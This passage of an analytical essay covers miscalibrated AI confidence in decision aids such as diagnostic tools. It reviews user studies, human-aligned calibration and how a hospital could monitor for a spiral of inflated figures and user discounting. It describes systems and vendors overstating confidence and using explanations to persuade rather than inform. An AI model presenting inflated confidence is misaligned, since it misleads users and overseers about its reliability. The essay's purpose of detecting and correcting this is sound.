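where a is the inflation and d is the user's markdown, as in the loop model. The a² term penalizes any departure from honest confidence, the other term penalizes the user's misreading, and λ sets their relative weight. The best choice is a = λd/(1 + λ), so g = λ/(1 + λ), which is always below 1.

The user described earlier reads an honest 70% as 66% and eventually removes all of the AI's inflation. The stated figure settles at 74% with λ = 1 and at 89% with λ = 4, but the user ends up reading either one as 66%, just as with an honest 70%. The developer therefore gains nothing from letting the listener model raise the figures once users have learned from outcomes.

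## Changing what users see and checking both sides in use

When an AI is overconfident after training, a vendor or hospital can tell users and let them correct its confidence figures themselves. This is cheap and requires no access to the model. In experiments so far, it has made people better informed about the AI but has not improved their decisions.

### Telling users that the confidence is wrong

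Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 126 people each for *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, later retitled *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. People working alone got about 65% right.

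In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without feedback and then judged 30 more. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed the fault. In the second experiment, a message before the practice round described the AI as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also got feedback during practice, including the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters then identified the fault.

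| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no support | Advice adopted, with message and feedback | Gain in accuracy, no support | Gain in accuracy, with message and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without support, people followed the overconfident AI too often when it was wrong and ignored the underconfident one too often when it was right. With the message and feedback, people followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. People who learned that the underconfident AI was better than it claimed trusted its accuracy less than participants without the message did. They followed its advice slightly more often, but that difference could easily be chance.

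A vendor that looked only at adoption would rank the inflated display first if users didn't know about the inflation, and well below the honest display if they did. Users improved most with the honest display in both cases.

The wording of the message may explain some of the overcorrection. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the AI in the experiment overstated its confidence by 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points would have read its 80% as 60% and concluded it was less accurate than an unaided person. A message such as "when it shows 80%, it is right about 70% of the time" would avoid this mistake, but the experiment did not test one.

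People also seem to treat poor calibration as a sign of poor accuracy. Li and colleagues found that trust in the AI's confidence figures and trust in its answers rose and fell together, and they suggest helping users judge the two separately. They regard better calibration as the real solution.

General warnings have a similar weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes." The other group first read a series of cards about specific risks, with examples. Average trust in such chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 in the first group and 2.73 in the second. Confidence in deciding when to use the chatbots did not differ significantly (3.97 and 3.85).

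The cards lowered trust more among people who understood language models poorly, who had trusted them more to begin with. People who understood the models well became more confident about when to use them. The cards also made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

Participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether their lower trust better matched the chatbots' reliability. The cards gave them no way to identify which answers to doubt. Such a warning may therefore add to the residual discount, because people would discount honest and inflated answers alike. Human advisers' disclosures of conflicts of interest have the same problem.

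### Honest figures that are hard to use

Even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead someone who has information of their own. Suppose an aid shows a doctor the chance that a patient has a disease, and the doctor has already formed a suspicion by examining the patient. The table shows how many patients in each of the four equal-sized groups have the disease.

| | Aid shows 40% | Aid shows 60% |
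|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects the disease | 70% have it | 60% have it |
| Doctor does not suspect it | 10% have it | 60% have it |

The aid is calibrated, since 40% of the patients marked 40% have the disease and 60% of those marked 60% do. But if treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 65%, then among patients they suspect have the disease, doctors should treat those marked 40% and not those marked 60%. No sensible doctor would guess this, because it means treating the patients with the lower figure. The pattern could arise if the 60% figures come from a blood test that already shows most of what anyone can know, while the 40% figures come from an inconclusive test, so the doctor's examination adds much more.

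Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many such situations. Their remedy starts with a condition they call human-alignment. If h is the person's own confidence that something is true and b is the AI's, perfect alignment means that

chance of being true given h and b ≤ chance of being true given h′ and b′

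whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′. In other words, if the doctor and the aid are both at least as confident about one patient as about another, the first patient must be at least as likely to have the disease. The example breaks this rule, because the chance falls from 70% to 60% as the aid's figure rises and the doctor's suspicion stays the same. Under perfect alignment, someone who becomes more willing to act as either confidence rises can make the best possible decisions. Small violations cost little.

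A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. The designer collects cases in which users stated their confidence before seeing the AI's, groups them by the user's confidence, and divides each group into bins by the AI's confidence. For each new case, the display shows the share of past cases in the matching bin that turned out to be true. In the example, the doctor would record whether they suspect the disease before the aid shows a figure. A patient previously marked 40% would then be marked 70% if the doctor suspects the disease and 10% if not. The doctor could then treat everyone marked above 65%.

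Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for alignment in the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes. The advice was close to aligned only for cities, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the advice alone. This suggests that alignment may help, but the four tasks differ in many other ways.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this more directly with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated, but for any given estimate, half of the piles were redder than it indicated and half were less red.

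Three groups of about 100 people used this AI. For one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards so that players saw too few red ones when the pile was redder than the AI's estimate, and too many when it was less red. This group had poor alignment. The other two groups saw either a fair sample or one skewed in the opposite direction, and both had better alignment. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. But the skewed cards also gave the first group worse information, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

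A fourth group allows a cleaner comparison because its players saw cards skewed in the same way as the first group's, but with the AI's figures adjusted using data from 302 other people. The adjustment reduced the largest violation of alignment from 20 percentage points to 12. Players in the fourth group ended on the best guess about two percentage points more often than those in the first, whether their first guess had been right or wrong, although the evidence for improvement after a wrong first guess was weak. The benefit was real but small, at least for an adjustment that removed less than half of the largest violation.

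Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how fast an ideal learner could find the best way to use an AI with and without alignment. With three levels of human confidence and 100 levels of AI confidence, the learner may have to find a separate best decision for each of 300 combinations. Under perfect alignment, it needs only three cut-offs, one for each level of human confidence. Without alignment, the learner's total loss over T decisions, compared with the best rule, is at least of the order of √(H × B × T) in the worst case, where H and B are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With alignment, the loss can be kept to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B. This learner is an algorithm that sees every outcome, but people learned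 a simpler version of the task in Li and Steyvers' study.

Adjusting for alignment can change a displayed figure as much as inflation does, but the new figures still match outcomes. In the card game, the AI's expected calibration error was 0.036 before the adjustment and 0.033 after it. A user who kept a long record of the adjusted figures would find no reason to discount them. The adjustment depends on how often the AI is right at each level of the user's confidence, not on whether the user follows the advice. If doctors began to ignore the aid, refitting it would not raise its figures, so g would be 0 in the loop model. But alignment does not remove the residual discount, so a doctor who reads every calibrated 70% as 60% would still do so.

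### Responding to distrust with reasons

An assistant can also respond to distrust with a short argument for its answer instead of a higher confidence figure. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did this when a user's trust fell below 5 out of 10. When trust rose above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

In tests with doctors and with laypeople answering science questions, the supporting arguments reduced the rejection of right answers when trust was low by 13% to 31%. The counter-arguments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers when trust was high by 10% to 23%. Making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before answering also helped. Showing a supporting argument every time was less useful and made the doctors' decisions worse.

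These arguments could dampen the spiral because they don't change the AI's stated confidence and so give users no new exaggeration to discount. Any trust they restore is warranted if they help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations could also become a new way to inflate confidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations to an AI's predictions made people more confident but no more accurate. Such explanations have the same effect as raising the AI's stated confidence percentage. If users then found that well-argued answers were often wrong, they would start to discount the arguments too, and a system that responded with longer arguments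 would continue the spiral.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an overconfident assistant that was right 64% of the time but showed the same range of confidence as the calibrated one. Users had low trust in it more often, and the supporting arguments helped them most. But its confidence figures remained inflated, and a vendor that saw acceptance recover would have less reason to correct them.

A vendor might also keep only the half of the design that increases acceptance, although Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling to clinicians may worry more about liability when doctors trust its product too much. An operator can check whether supporting arguments inform users or merely persuade them by comparing how much the arguments raise acceptance of right answers and of wrong ones. The operator should repeat the check over months, since the experiments covered only 30 questions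 per person and revealed the correct answer after each one.

### How an operator could spot a spiral

An operator, such as the hospital that uses the diagnostic aid, can look for a spiral by tracking three gaps from one release to the next:

- the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which measures inflation
- the gap between users' reading of the figures and accuracy, which shows how far users are from the truth
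- the gap between new and experienced users' readings, which shows how much users have learned to mark down

Suppose the hospital keeps 400 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and runs each release of the aid on all of them. It also shows doctors some of the aid's confidence figures and asks, for each one, how many of 100 suggestions with that figure they expect to be right, because this can't be worked out from how many suggestions they accept. The results below are made up.

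| Release | Average stated confidence | Suggestions right | New doctors' reading | Experienced doctors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| 2 | 77% | 71% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 83% | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| 4 | 88% | 70% | 83% | 65% |

The aid has not improved, but its stated confidence has risen by 17 points. Experienced doctors have discounted each increase and still read the figures as about 65%, while new doctors believe most of what they see. The gap between the two groups has grown from 1 point to 18. An average could hide this gap. If half the doctors were new at release 4, the average reading would be 74%, only four points above the truth, even though new doctors would be reading 13 points too high and experienced doctors five points too low.

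If experienced doctors' readings rose along with the stated figures, the doctors would probably not be finding out how their cases turned out. If the figures were accurate but experienced doctors' readings kept falling, the cause might be an earlier version's errors or bad experiences with other software.

The table is consistent with a spiral but does not prove one, because training could have inflated the confidence shown in each release regardless of what doctors did. The hospital should ask the vendor why the figures changed. If the vendor fits the display to usage data, it could fit one version to data from trusting doctors and another to data from sceptical ones. If the version fitted to sceptical doctors showed higher confidence, that would show that discounting leads to inflation.

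Accuracy measured on 400 cases will differ from the true figure by chance, usually by no more than about 4.5 points. The hospital could therefore detect the six-point gap at release 2, but probably not a gap of two or three points.

Automatic monitoring can help check the AI's side. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that updates its measure of calibration as outcomes arrive and raises an alert when the error passes a threshold. The monitor should check the figures doctors see as well as the model's original figures. An alert could also have an innocent cause, such as a change in the patient population. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that hospitals should treat calibration error over time as a main clinical risk, and warns that clinicians may make the error worse as they adapt to a model.

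### A system that logged both sides

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimated both its own trustworthiness and the user's trust in it during use. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. The trustworthiness score used good and bad events that hidden observers recorded. The trust score used people's ratings and whether they accepted the chatbot's answers. When the two scores were too far apart, the system flagged the user's trust as too high or too low and displayed a message.

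The design had a serious mistake, which was visible in the log. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test. Users' scores, which came from a questionnaire, started at 0.658 on average. The system therefore began every session by classifying the user as trusting it too little, before the user had seen any answers. Users in this state saw a message that the system "performs well in general" and that they could rely on it.

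The same mistake could start a spiral, because a monitor that overestimates an AI's accuracy will treat reasonable caution as distrust and encourage users to rely on the AI more. The messages seem to have had little effect here. Without any other intervention, users' scores stayed the same in 26 of 38 steps with too little trust and in 21 of 26 steps with too much.

Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should start with evidence about the specific task, or report nothing until it has some. They also want it to record what produced each score, because the difference between two scores cannot show which one is wrong. Separate columns for stated confidence, accuracy and users' readings serve this purpose in the hospital's table. The chatbot's log did not include stated confidence, so it could not have revealed overstated confidence. The observers also introduced flaws and chose when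 to intervene, so the study is better evidence about the log's design than about how users behave.

### Keeping the same scale across versions

Users can apply what they learned from one version to the next only if the confidence figures keep their meaning. A vendor could promise that in every release, suggestions marked 70% will be right about 70% of the time on a fixed set of test cases. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) compares this kind of testing to checking a measuring instrument against a standard and recalibrating it regularly. Someone other than the vendor should keep at least some of the test cases private, so that the vendor cannot tune the display to them.

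With a fixed scale, a better model may still mark more of its suggestions 95%, as long as about 95% of those are right. The average stated confidence can therefore rise because the model has improved, so the hospital should judge it only alongside accuracy.

Returning to an honest scale after a period of inflation is harder. By release 4, the experienced doctors in the table keep less than a third of the stated log-odds. If release 5 showed an honest 70% without explanation, those doctors would read it as about 57%, while new doctors would read it as 66%.

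Announcing the change should help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that just telling users about a model update can help repair trust after failures, and that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. The announcement should therefore include the correction itself, for example that suggestions which used to show 88% will now show 70% because they are right 70% of the time. A change to the display, such as a new label beside the percentage, would remind doctors not to apply their old discount to the new figures.
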